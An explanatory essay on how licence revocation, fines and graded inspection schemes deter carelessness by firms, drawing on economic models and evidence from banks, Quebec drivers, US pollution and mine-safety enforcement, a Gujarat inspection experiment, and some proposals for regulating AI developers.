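A study of a plant's weaknesses can become evidence against the firm that commissioned it. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) ask whether firms or regulators should investigate the harm a new product may do. In their model, a firm divides limited resources between developing the product and looking for harm before launch. Putting more into the search makes it more likely that everyone learns how harmful the product is, but less likely that the firm has a product to sell. The paper cites the AI developer OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team.

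The regulator can act only after launch, and it counts the benefits to consumers but not the firm's profits. If the harm is known, it can ban the product, or allow it and fine the firm up to the whole profit. If the harm is unknown, it can investigate within a fixed budget, but it cannot fine the firm without proof. The law determines whether it can ban the product as a precaution. Lawmakers can therefore influence the regulator through the size of the fines, the power to ban without proof and the investigation budget.

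Society gains from a product if the benefit to consumers plus the profit exceeds the harm. A regulator that ignores profit is too ready to ban products, and lawmakers have to correct for this. If the expected harm is less than the total benefit but more than the benefit to consumers, lawmakers should forbid precautionary bans and limit the regulator's budget, because it would otherwise investigate too much. If the expected harm exceeds the total benefit, they should permit precautionary bans and set fines equal to the whole profit. Because the regulator counts fines as a gain to consumers, these fines give it as much reason as society has to find out whether the product is safe enough to keep.

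Both solutions remove the firm's incentive to research whether its product is harmful. Where precautionary bans are forbidden, an unexamined product stays on the market, and evidence of harm can only lead to a fine or a ban. Where the regulator bans unexamined products, a firm could save its product by showing that the harm is tolerable, but it would then pay its whole profit in fines. Figueroa and colleagues prove that the firm does no research into harm whenever these tools make the regulator act efficiently.

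To get a firm to do any research, lawmakers have to accept worse decisions from the regulator. They must allow bans without proof, keep fines below the firm's profit and limit the regulator's investigations, so that the firm fears a ban and has a profit to protect. This works only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, and it is not always worth doing. In one set of numerical examples, consumers and the firm each gain 1 from the product. When the expected harm is 1.49, it would be efficient for the firm to spend 40% of its resources on research, but the best available rules lead it to spend nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, they lead it to spend 38%, compared with an efficient 43%.

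Competition can reduce research further. In another example, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on research. When two firms compete for the whole market, each spends about 31% if luck plays a large part in who wins, and nothing if luck plays a small part.

This model covers bans on products that firms cannot easily change, such as asbestos or lead paint, rather than the loss of a licence. A power company that finds a cracked valve can replace it and so reduce its risk of losing its licence. A firm gains from not looking for faults only if looking would raise its expected costs overall.

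Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the example firm's plant has a defect that raises the accident rate from 1% to 3% a year. Repairing it would cost $100m a year. After an accident, the regulator always revokes the licence if the firm knew of the defect and did not repair it, and otherwise revokes it one time in four. If the licence is worth $5bn, the firm expects to lose $15m a year if it does not look for the defect. If it looks and repairs any defect it finds, it expects to lose $22.5m a year, including repairs, plus the cost of the search, so it is better off not looking.

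The regulator can reverse this by treating a failure to look as harshly as a failure to repair. The firm would then lose $60m a year by not looking, and would search for the defect as long as the search cost less than $37.5m a year. The regulator can enforce a duty to look if it can check that the firm carried out the tests, though a firm may try to satisfy the duty with a superficial study. Leniency towards firms that report what they find also helps. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in an earlier version of their paper, recommend that regulators punish firms less harshly for revealing proof of harm.

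### How a fine would compare

A firm facing a $5bn fine it could afford would have the same reasons to hide accidents, buy better records and avoid awkward studies as a firm facing the loss of a $5bn licence, because those responses depend on the size of the penalty and what triggers it. Revocation does make concealment somewhat harder to prevent. A regulator can easily reduce a fine for a firm that reports an accident, but it can reduce the loss of a licence only if it can close part of the business.

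The threat of revocation is more likely than the threat of a fine to leave a firm with too little to protect. A firm that expects to lose its licence over its last accident has less reason to prevent the next one, because it can't lose the same licence again. A firm that expects a $5bn fine for its last accident, and could afford a second, has as much reason as before to take care, because another accident would add another $5bn. A fine weakens the incentive as revocation does only if it would bankrupt the firm, and revocation is most needed for firms that cannot pay such fines.

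Revoking licences for concealment can create this problem too. A firm that has hidden an accident, and has an even chance of being found out, has only half of its licence's value left to protect. If the licence is worth less than $10bn, the firm has too little reason to take care from then on. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the reduction in penalty for a confession should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they have a lot. A regulator following this rule would still reduce the penalty for a late report. The firm could then confess, accept a limited penalty and again have the rest of its licence's value to protect.

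## The view that revocation works only behind inspections and smaller penalties

A regulator that can only revoke licences can do nothing between accidents, and after one it must either close the firm or leave it unpunished. Most regulators therefore also inspect, warn and fine. According to one influential view, revocation should be the last and rarest in a series of increasingly severe penalties, and its main use is to make firms respond to the milder ones.

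### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite picture the series as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases end, the regulator tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes fines, then suspends the licence, and finally, at the narrow top, revokes it. The regulator moves up when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm starts to cooperate. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, had earlier used game theory to show when such a strategy can sustain cooperation. The regulator has to be both "vengeful and forgiving", and firms must care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain from evasion.

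Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a firm is more likely to cooperate when first asked if the regulator's last penalty is severe. Suppose inspectors discover that the example firm has stopped taking care and ask it to resume, which costs $100m a year. If the regulator can only fine it $20m a year, the firm will pay the fine and go on saving the $100m. Now suppose the regulator fines the firm $20m after one month of refusal and revokes its $5bn licence after two. The firm will have to resume care to keep its licence, and refusing for the first month would save it about $8m but cost it the $20m fine. It therefore resumes care when first asked, and the regulator never has to impose a penalty.

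The steps have to follow each other quickly, because if they were a year apart, the firm would gain $80m by waiting for the fine before complying.

Starting with smaller penalties also makes revocation more credible. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom dare to use it, and firms know this. Refusing to comply is also better evidence of carelessness than an accident is. In the earlier example, one accident raised the chance that a firm was careless only to 25%, too little to justify closing it. A firm that still refuses to take care again after a warning and a fine is certainly careless, so the regulator has good reason to close it. If the firm gives way at the last moment, the regulator has obtained the care it wanted.

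Persuasion and warnings may achieve little by themselves. In a study of American water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) detected no effect from sanctions other than fines.

### A worse penalty for a worse lapse

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1970) gives another reason for grading penalties. A thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Heavier penalties for worse offences provide what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, which a regulator gives up if it revokes the licence for every lapse.

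Suppose a firm with a $1bn licence can postpone half its maintenance, which saves $60m a year and raises the annual accident rate by 0.2 percentage points, or all of it, which saves $100m and raises the rate by two points. Inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering either lapse, and there is no penalty for accidents. If the firm loses its licence for either lapse, the expected loss is $50m, so it gains $10m by postponing half and $50m by postponing everything, and it postpones everything. If the penalty for postponing half is instead a $100m fine, the expected penalty for that lapse falls to $5m. The firm then gains $55m by postponing half, so it does that instead. If each accident does $20bn of harm, the milder rule reduces expected harm by $360m a year.

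The milder rule would be a mistake if the firm's licence were worth $5bn. The firm would commit neither lapse if it could lose the licence for either, because the expected loss would be $250m. But a fine of less than $1.2bn would not deter it from postponing half its maintenance. Grading penalties therefore helps when the regulator cannot deter the smaller lapse anyway, but can do harm when the threat of revocation would deter it.

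Fines are often too small to deter much. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, finds that an employer who expects the typical penalty for a first violation of the federal minimum wage and overtime law has an incentive to comply only if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 88%. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, show that where deterrence is already weak, lower penalties for companies that report themselves or adopt compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable and so increase the harm.

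### Moving firms between light and heavy inspection

American firms often obeyed environmental rules even though the expected penalty for breaking them was smaller than the cost of compliance. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, offers an explanation in which the regulator inspects one group of firms lightly and another heavily, and moves firms between the groups according to their record. A small fine then deters more, because a firm also cares which group it will be in next year.

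Cason and Gangadharan (2006) assign numbers to this model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. If we halve their amounts and read them as millions of dollars, care costs $100m a year, as it does for the example firm.

| | Lightly inspected group | Heavily inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if the firm fails it | $25m | $150m |
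| What follows if the firm fails | It moves to the heavily inspected group | It stays |
| What follows if the firm passes | It stays | It has a 90% chance of moving to the lightly inspected group |

Inspectors can tell for certain whether a firm is taking care, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. In present value, a firm that starts in the lightly inspected group would spend $1bn if it always took care and pay $500m in fines if it never did. Its cheapest policy, at $300m, is to take care only while under heavy inspection.

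Under heavy inspection, the expected fine is $75m a year, so a firm that considered only the current year would pay it rather than spend $100m on care. But care also gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to the other group, where its future costs are $139m lower. That chance is worth $56m today, which is more than the extra $25m the firm spends by taking care. Harrington calls this effect leverage.

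Under leverage, the firm takes care only 31% of the time in the long run, because it spends the other 69% under light inspection, when it skips care.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who could pay to comply or risk a fine. In the treatment that matches the table, the model predicts nobody under heavy inspection will break the rules, but participants broke them 37% of the time. When passing an inspection gave only a 10% chance of release, the model predicts everybody will break the rules, but participants did so 49% of the time. The prospect of release changed behaviour in the predicted direction, but by far less than the model predicts. Firms may also comply for reasons other than leverage. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest that the regulator overlooks violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others.

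Revocation can serve as a third state. If failing an inspection in the heavily inspected group means losing a $5bn licence, a firm will take care for as long as it is in that group, even if it has little chance of leaving. The regulator can therefore keep firms there longer. If it cuts the chance of release after a passed inspection from 90% to 10%, firms take care 80% of the time instead of 31%, but the regulator makes 44 inspections a year for every 100 firms instead of 29. Without the threat of revocation, the same change would make firms stop taking care altogether, because with so little chance of release they would rather pay the fines.

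Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) describes a scheme that needs far fewer inspections. The tax authority audits one group of taxpayers every year and never lets them leave. Most taxpayers belong to a group that it rarely audits, but one dishonest return would move them into the group it always audits. That threat keeps them honest, so in theory the always-audited group is empty.

If revocation replaced permanent auditing, most firms would hold their licences on a final warning. A 2% yearly chance of inspection would be enough to make the example firm take care if it stood to lose $5bn, but the chance would have to be 67% if it faced only a $150m fine.

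Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes fail compliant firms by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in the third state, though this could take a long time. Suppose inspectors fail 80% of careless firms and 10% of careful ones. The chance of inspection then has to be 2.9%, and a careful firm would lose its licence by mistake about once in 350 years. A greater difficulty is that the regulator would have to close a power station for failing an inspection when nobody had been hurt.

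### When to inspect

Inspectors can seldom tell for certain whether a firm is taking care. They may find worn valves and untrained operators, but a careless firm may also pass. Let i be the yearly chance of an inspection, and d the amount by which carelessness raises the chance of failing it. If the firm loses its licence after a failed inspection, and with probability ρ after an accident, care pays if

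(Δλ × ρ + i × d) × V ≥ c.

Suppose inspectors visit the example firm every other year on average, and carelessness raises its chance of failing an inspection by only 20 percentage points. Carelessness then raises the firm's yearly chance of losing its licence by ten points through inspections and two through accidents. Adding inspections cuts the licence value needed to make the firm take care from $5bn to $833m. If carelessness raises the accident rate only from 1% to 1.1%, inspections cut the value needed from $100bn to about $990m. Even poor inspections therefore help greatly when accidents are weak evidence of carelessness.

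The timing of inspections matters too. If inspectors come every January, a utility can retrain its operators in December and neglect their training for the rest of the year. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out when surprise visits are better than scheduled ones. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and persists for some time, and hidden effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. An inspection costs the regulator money and publicly reveals the firm's current quality.

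If the regulator mainly wants to induce effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, so that the firm never has a safe period in which to relax. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because a visit soon after the last one would reveal little. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection and the FAA's aircraft checks as an example of periodic inspection.

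When both aims matter, the best policy combines the two methods. After inspecting a firm, the regulator does not inspect it again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

The firm in this model stands to lose its reputation, not its licence. Varas and colleagues expect that adding direct punishments would reduce the temptation to shirk and so strengthen the case for scheduled inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, likewise find scheduled inspections best when the firm is supposed to report its own lapses. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, studies a case closer to licensing, in which a medical board cannot pay or fine a doctor but can end the relationship after bad news. Wong concludes that the board should check at random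 times, and less often but more thoroughly as the doctor's clean record lengthens.

### Inspectors with a licence to lose

Inspectors can also neglect their work. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the results it wants, each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and a regulator that did not deliver those results could lose its licence. California passed a law on independent verifiers in 2026.

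The threat of revocation may work better on an inspection company than on a power company. Suppose an inspection company oversees 20 firms like the example firm and loses its licence whenever one of them has a serious accident. It earns $20m a year and could save $10m by inspecting superficially, but its clients would then stop taking care, and the yearly chance of at least one serious accident would rise from 18% to 46%. Because the company's licence is worth about $71m, the extra risk would cost it about $19m a year, which is more than it would save, so it inspects properly. The government also has less reason to hesitate to revoke the licence, because rival inspectors can take over the clients without anyone losing electricity. But even a diligent inspection company would lose its licence through bad luck every five or six years on average, so here too the government would do better to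 revoke only after a finding of fault.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies a similar idea to inspectors' pay. In the model, private regulators choose whether to invest in detecting unsafe conduct, and those that do not invest detect nothing. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to take precautions, which would slow them down in a race with a rival. Both groups gradually copy their most successful peers.

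In this model, it doesn't work to pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Companies behave safely under a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator except those that fail to detect an unsafe company. If companies take precautions only under good regulators, good regulators keep their payment and bad ones lose it. Regulators then have a reason to invest in good detection as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost.

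Under the paper's main assumptions, the best detection rate is about 60%. At lower rates, more companies take risks that are bad for society, and at higher rates, regulators also deter some risks that would have been worth taking. One of these assumptions is that a company caught behaving unsafely has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. With a harsher penalty, a lower detection rate would be enough. Bova and colleagues considered barring offenders from AI development altogether, but thought this implausible for companies with a strong foothold in the market.

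The scheme still needs public inspectors, because the government cannot know whose payment to withhold unless it finds out for itself what the private regulators missed.

Private regulators may also side with the companies that choose and pay them, and public inspectors may hope for jobs in the industry. Bova and colleagues do not model this kind of capture, though they suggest that a company would find it harder to win over many competing regulators than one. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a part in its negotiations with firms. If half the inspectors in the earlier example ignored what they saw, inspections would add five percentage points instead of ten to a careless firm's yearly chance of losing its licence. The licence would then have to be worth about $1.4bn, up from $833m, to make the firm take care.

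### Licences that depend on test results

A regulator may be able to test a company's product without seeing how the company made it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can run an AI model on test cases but cannot examine its workings. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence under which its revenue depends on the test results. A provider that knows its model is bad should expect to lose money on every licence, while one that knows its model is good should be able to find a profitable one.

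Suppose the fee is $15m, and a licence brings in $100m if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A bad model has a 10% chance of passing, so its provider would earn $10m on average, less than the fee, and would stay out. A good model has a 50% chance, so its provider would earn $50m on average and would enter. The regulator does not need to work out which model is good, because each provider acts on what it knows about its own model.

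Singh and colleagues prove that licences can separate good providers from bad ones in this way if and only if the set of failing test-result distributions is closed and convex. Convexity means that mixing two failing models never produces a passing one. A rule that a lending model must approve between 40% and 60% of applicants breaks this condition. One model that approves 20% and another that approves 80% both fail, but a provider that switched between them at random would approve 50% and pass. The regulator cannot fix this by changing the licence, because the mixture's expected revenue is the average of what the two bad models would earn, so any licence that attracts the mixture also attracts at least one of them. A rule that accuracy must exceed some threshold satisfies the condition.

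This result concerns performance that tests can reveal, so it does not show that a regulator can license a firm according to its hidden care. In any test of reasonable length, a power station that has one serious accident a century will look much like one that has three. The main model also covers only entry to the market, and has no stage at which a provider could lose its licence for becoming careless later.

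### What revocation adds

Whether revocation adds to the deterrence from inspections and fines depends on how much inspections reveal and how much the firm can pay. Suppose the example firm can pay $1bn before going bankrupt, and it is fined after every accident and every failed inspection. With the inspections described above, carelessness adds 12 percentage points to its yearly chance of a fine. A fine of $833m is then enough to make it take care, and since the firm can pay that much, revocation adds no further deterrence.

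If inspections add only five percentage points, the firm's total chance of being penalised is 7% a year. A $1bn fine, the most it can pay, then has an expected cost of only $70m a year. Care costs $100m, so the threat of losing the licence has to supply the other $30m, which it would if the licence were worth about $430m on top of the $1bn. For this firm, revocation makes a difference only if inspections contribute less than eight percentage points, because at eight fines alone are enough. A poorer firm can pay less in fines, so inspections would have to contribute more before fines alone were enough.

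The cost of inspections is unlikely to change this conclusion for a power station. If each inspection cost $5m, inspecting every other year would cost $2.5m a year, while care prevents $400m of expected harm when an accident does $20bn of damage. The cost matters more when the regulator oversees thousands of small firms. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that a regulator can manage with fewer inspections than in Harrington's scheme by moving firms into the heavily inspected group at random and releasing them only after they pass an inspection.

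Revocation after an accident also provides some protection against captured inspectors. Even an inspector who would overlook a worn valve can't overlook an explosion, so a firm that has won over its inspectors still has a reason to prevent one. Revocation also removes a firm that cannot or will not become careful, whereas a fine that the firm can afford leaves it in the industry.

If firms always comply at the lower steps of the graded system, the regulator never has to revoke a licence, and firms may begin to doubt that it would. An occasional suspension shows that the regulator is willing to stop production, but not that it would do so permanently. The system also punishes a first offence mildly, which is reasonable for a missed inspection date but far too lenient if the first offence anyone notices is a catastrophe.

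## Do firms take more care when they have a licence to lose?

The licence condition predicts that a firm is more likely to take care if its licence is worth more, or if carelessness adds more to its chance of losing the licence. Like the regulator, researchers testing this cannot see care, so they study something they can see, such as a bank's capital, a driver's traffic offences or a factory's spending on pollution control. They also need differences in licence values, or in the chance of losing a licence, that are unconnected with how careful the firms already were, and such differences are hard to find.

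### Banks whose charters lost value

American deposit insurance charged every bank the same rate regardless of its risk. This had always given banks a reason to take risks, yet major problems appeared only in the early 1980s, after about fifty years. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributes the delay to the value of bank charters. When competition grew, charters lost value, and banks chose riskier assets and held less capital.

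Keeley's working paper tests this on 85 large American banking companies between 1970 and 1986. Nobody can directly observe a charter's value, so Keeley used the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. If investors value a bank at more than its loans and buildings, the difference may be the value of its charter. Banks with higher ratios had more capital relative to their assets. They also paid a smaller interest premium on large uninsured deposits, whose owners would lose money if the bank failed. *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, a later paper that uses the same ratio, recounts the argument that growing competition eroded charter values in the 1970s and into the 1980s.

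The theory predicts these results, but other causes could produce them. Suppose a bank has loans of $100 in its accounts, deposits of $92 and a charter worth $4. Its shares are worth $12, so the market value of its assets (shares plus deposits) is $104 and the ratio of market to book value is 1.04. Now a local recession reduces the true value of the loans to $94, while the accounts still show $100. The shares fall to $6 and the ratio to 0.98, and the bank is much closer to failure. To a researcher, charter value would appear to have fallen as risk rose, although the charter is still worth $4 and the owners have done nothing differently.

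Part of the link with capital is arithmetic, because Keeley measured capital at market value, which includes the charter. If the example bank's charter rises in value from $4 to $8, its capital rises from 11.5% of its assets to 14.8% without the owners investing anything. The evidence from interest on uninsured deposits doesn't have this problem, but it still has the one about the recession.

Risk can also change the value of the charter. A bank that plans to gamble expects to fail sooner, so its future profits are worth less, as in Suarez's model. This makes charters look like a stronger deterrent than they are. Deposit insurance makes them look weaker, because the insurer bears some of the losses, so taking more risk can raise the value of a bank's shares and therefore the ratio.

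Later research on American banks gave mixed results. Demsetz and colleagues (1996) and Galloway and colleagues (1997) also found that banks with valuable charters were less risky. Gorton and Rosen (1995) instead attributed the risky lending of the 1980s to managers whom shareholders could not easily dismiss, and who took risks that did not benefit the owners. If that is right, the owners may have had plenty to lose but too little control over lending.

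The relation between charter value and risk-taking may also reverse as a bank gets into trouble, since owners with little left to lose tend to gamble. A sample that mixes safe banks with nearly insolvent ones can therefore show a weak average relation even if charter value strongly affects how much risk the safe banks take.

Even a perfect estimate would show only how banks respond to V. It would not show how they respond to ρ, the chance that a regulator withdraws a licence from a firm that could carry on, because a failed bank usually loses its future profits whether or not the regulator is strict. Capital is also visible to supervisors, unlike the quality of an operator's training.

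### Drivers close to the limit

Traffic offences are common, and authorities routinely suspend driving licences for them. Many countries use a points system, in which each offence adds points to a driver's record and a driver with too many points loses his licence. Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, analyse how such a system should work. In their model, the threat of losing a licence deters most drivers, and the few it does not deter lose theirs and leave the road. Fines complement the threat and should be as high as the law allows. They also consider whether drivers should be able to redeem their points, and whether a driver should lose his licence at once for a very serious offence.

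Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2009), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, extend this model and test it on drivers in Quebec. Let uₙ be the value that a driver with n points places on his future. Another offence would reduce it to uₙ₊₁. If d is the yearly value of being able to drive, e the effort he makes and λ(e) his rate of offences, then

r × uₙ = d − [e + λ(e) × (uₙ − uₙ₊₁)],

where he chooses e to make the expression in square brackets as small as possible. A driver with more points has a worse future, so the left side is smaller and the bracket must be larger. That can happen only if the next offence would cost him more. He therefore takes more care with every point he gains.

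By the same reasoning, a power company waited until its last chance before taking care, because accidents are so rare that a dollar lost at the next one is equivalent to about nine cents lost today. Quebec's drivers averaged 0.169 convicted offences a year, so at the same 10% discount rate, a dollar lost at the next offence is equivalent to about 63 cents lost today. A driver therefore has reason to be careful well before he reaches the limit.

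In Quebec the limit was 12 points until January 1990 and 15 afterwards. An offence added 2.4 points on average, and the points expired after two years, so a driver needed about six convictions in two years to lose his licence. He could recover it after a set period if he passed a new exam.

Pinquet and colleagues followed 41,290 driving licences from 1985 to 1992. Bad drivers collect more points, so if points had no effect on conduct, drivers with more points would commit more offences. A fall in the offence rate as points accumulate would therefore be evidence of deterrence. It would also understate the effect, because deterrence has to offset the difference between good and bad drivers before the rate can fall.

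The table shows the estimated rates after allowing for age, sex, place of residence, type of licence and other factors.

| Points in the past two years | Share of observations | Offence rate (clean record = 1) | Accident rate (clean record = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2.21 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 0.72% | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 0.55% | 2.40 | 2.09 |
| 9 | 0.43% | 2.15 | 2.22 |
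| 10 | 0.32% | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| 11 | 0.06% | 2.47 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 0.04% | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| 13–14 | 0.04% | 1.77 | 1.25 |

Offences rise with a driver's points up to seven and then fall. A driver who goes from seven points to nine commits 19% fewer offences. The drop from seven points is statistically significant at every higher level except 11. If points did not deter anyone, a departure this large from a steadily rising pattern would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 times.

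This is the clearest evidence that people behave differently when they are close to losing a licence, though it is less clear that they drive more safely. Accidents keep rising up to ten points, and the estimates above that come from very few drivers. Pinquet and colleagues could not separate the accidents a driver caused from those he did not, which would hide some of the effect. They also suggest that drivers near the limit may watch for radar without otherwise changing how they drive, much as a company may improve its records without improving its valves.

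The insurer also sends drivers a warning when they pass seven points, which is where the decline begins. Some drivers may not have known their points total and might have responded to an earlier letter. Police officers may hesitate to book a driver who is about to lose his licence, which would reduce recorded offences without changing how drivers behave. Pinquet and colleagues think that officers had no general policy of doing so.

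A second change allows a comparison with financial penalties. From December 1992, Quebec's insurer charged drivers according to their points. The charge for two years ranged from C$50 for drivers with up to three points to C$398 for those with 15 or more. Offences fell by 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 16%. Pinquet and colleagues calculate that the reform added only about C$12 to the expected cost of an offence, on top of an average fine of C$130. The interval covers only sampling error. The reform applied to every driver, so there was no comparison group, and the police may have issued more warnings instead of points once points cost money.

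Only 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points. Pinquet and colleagues therefore conclude that fines, which every driver faces from the first offence, were on average the most effective of the three incentives. They estimate that, at a discount rate of 3%, a suspension costs a driver with a clean record between C$700 and C$1,178.

Firms differ from drivers in three relevant ways. A driver chooses his own speed and may be hurt if he crashes, while the manager who cuts a training budget may have left the company long before its licence is in danger. The authorities can suspend a driver's licence without hesitation because nobody else's electricity depends on it. A careless driver soon learns how near he is to the limit, but a careless power company can go for decades without an accident. The Quebec results support the threat of revocation where the firm knows that it is close to the limit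 and expects the regulator to act.

### Factories and the cost of staying in trouble

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act more severely against plants with worse records. A plant with an unresolved violation gets more inspections. If the violation is serious or the plant keeps offending, the EPA can name it a "high priority violator", which brings still more inspections and much higher fines until the plant has resolved every violation. This is close to Harrington's scheme of moving firms between light and heavy inspection.

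Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimate the effect of the escalation using data on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Plants complied about 96% of the time. Ordinary violators invested in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters, and high priority violators in 17.5%.

High priority violators also have bigger problems to fix, so that difference alone does not show that plants feared the higher fines. Blundell and colleagues build a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections and fines it can expect if it doesn't invest. They choose the investment costs that best reproduce what plants did. For the most common type of plant, an investment is as costly as a $450,000 fine. They then use the model to predict what plants would do under other rules.

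| Fines | Share of plants that are high priority violators | Average fines per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53m |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% (14.4) | $320 | $4.04m (1.19) |
| Same fine for all violators, damage unchanged | 2.8% (0.7) | $1,980 (1,620) | $1.53m |
| Fines for high priority violators doubled | 1.0% (0.03) | $360 (30) | $1.48m (0.02) |

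Standard errors are in brackets. Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep damage the same. Both estimates are uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the damage runs from $1.7m to $6.4m, so escalation almost certainly helps in this model, but the benefit could be small or very large. Doubling the top fines would add little to what the existing ones achieve.

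These are predictions from a model, not observations of plants under a different policy. The analysis also leaves out two kinds of hidden care. The model treats violations as arriving by chance, so it measures how quickly plants repair a known problem, not how hard they try to avoid one. The data record only large investments, not small improvements in how a plant runs its processes. Blundell and colleagues note that they have understated the value of escalating enforcement if plants respond to it by also making more of these small improvements.

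A plant in this model also does not risk losing its permit. The top step brings only fines and scrutiny, and the model treats closures as unrelated to enforcement. The EPA published a watch list of high priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations, and the list appears to have attracted attention from local politicians and environmental groups. Some plants may have invested as much to get off the list as to avoid the fines.

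### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) persuaded it to take part in an experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, 481 of the 960 highly polluting plants in the sample received extra inspections and the other 479 did not. A lottery decided which plants got them, so any later difference between the groups should come from the inspections or from chance.

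The inspection teams could not choose where to make the extra visits. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed one early in the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reported in a preliminary analysis that inspections rose from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations at these plants and threatened them with closure more often.

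Yet the plants complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found few extreme polluters. They estimate that when officials choose which plants to inspect, as they usually do, inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The weak response would make sense if plants thought that a failed inspection would rarely close them. Suppose carelessness makes the example firm, with its $5bn licence, 20 percentage points more likely to fail each inspection, and one failure in a hundred leads to closure. Going from two inspections a year to four then adds only $20m a year to the expected cost of carelessness, a fifth of what care costs. If every failure led to closure, the two extra inspections would add about $2bn.

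The experiment therefore tests the effect of changing the number of inspections while the threat of closure stays the same. It would have tested the threat itself if the lottery had also determined which plants would close after a second failure. It is still the best evidence here on cause and effect, and it gives reason to doubt that inspections will work just because the law allows closure. It also concerns pollution, which an inspector can measure at the chimney, so care that an inspector cannot observe might respond even less.

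### Mines with a pattern of violations

American law has had a penalty close to partial suspension since 1977. If a mine repeatedly breaks safety rules in ways that are reasonably likely to cause serious injury or illness, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can declare a "pattern of violations". According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021), if the agency finds another such violation within 90 days, it must order miners out of the affected area until the operator corrects it. Each further serious violation brings another withdrawal order, until the mine either passes a complete inspection without a serious violation or goes 90 days without a withdrawal order.

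Safety+Health's *MSHA issues new pattern of violations rule* reported that MSHA first carried out this threat in 2011, 33 years after the law took effect. MSHA had to warn a mine about a potential pattern of violations before putting it in this status, and it let operators avoid the penalty by reducing their violations after the warning. It also could not count citations that an operator was still contesting, which gave operators a reason to contest them.

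An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. After MSHA disclosed that a computer error had left the mine off its list of mines with a potential pattern of violations, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) examined the screening system. A new rule in 2013 abolished the preliminary warning and let the agency count contested citations. ISHN's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule* (2013) reported that three mines received notices that October.

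The change made the penalty much more likely but left the value of a mine about the same, so it is a promising test of how firms respond to ρ. Before any mine had responded, MSHA forecast that the rule would prevent nearly 1,800 non-fatal injuries over ten years, according to *A Victory for American Coal Miners*, a comment by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supported the rule.

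Comparing the worst mines before and after they received notices would exaggerate the effect, because MSHA picks mines that have just had an unusually bad year. If 1,000 equally safe mines each average four serious injuries a year, about 21 of them will by chance have nine or more in a given year, with an average of 9.6. The next year those 21 will again average about four, a fall of 58%, even if MSHA does nothing.

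Comparing the whole industry before and after 2013 avoids that error but introduces others. MSHA had tightened its enforcement in other ways after the explosion, and coal production was falling. The rule may also affect how many injuries operators report. One set of criteria applies to a mine only if its injuries are worse than the average for mines of its type, so an operator near the limit gains by not reporting an injury. MSHA's audits have found accidents and injuries that operators had not reported.

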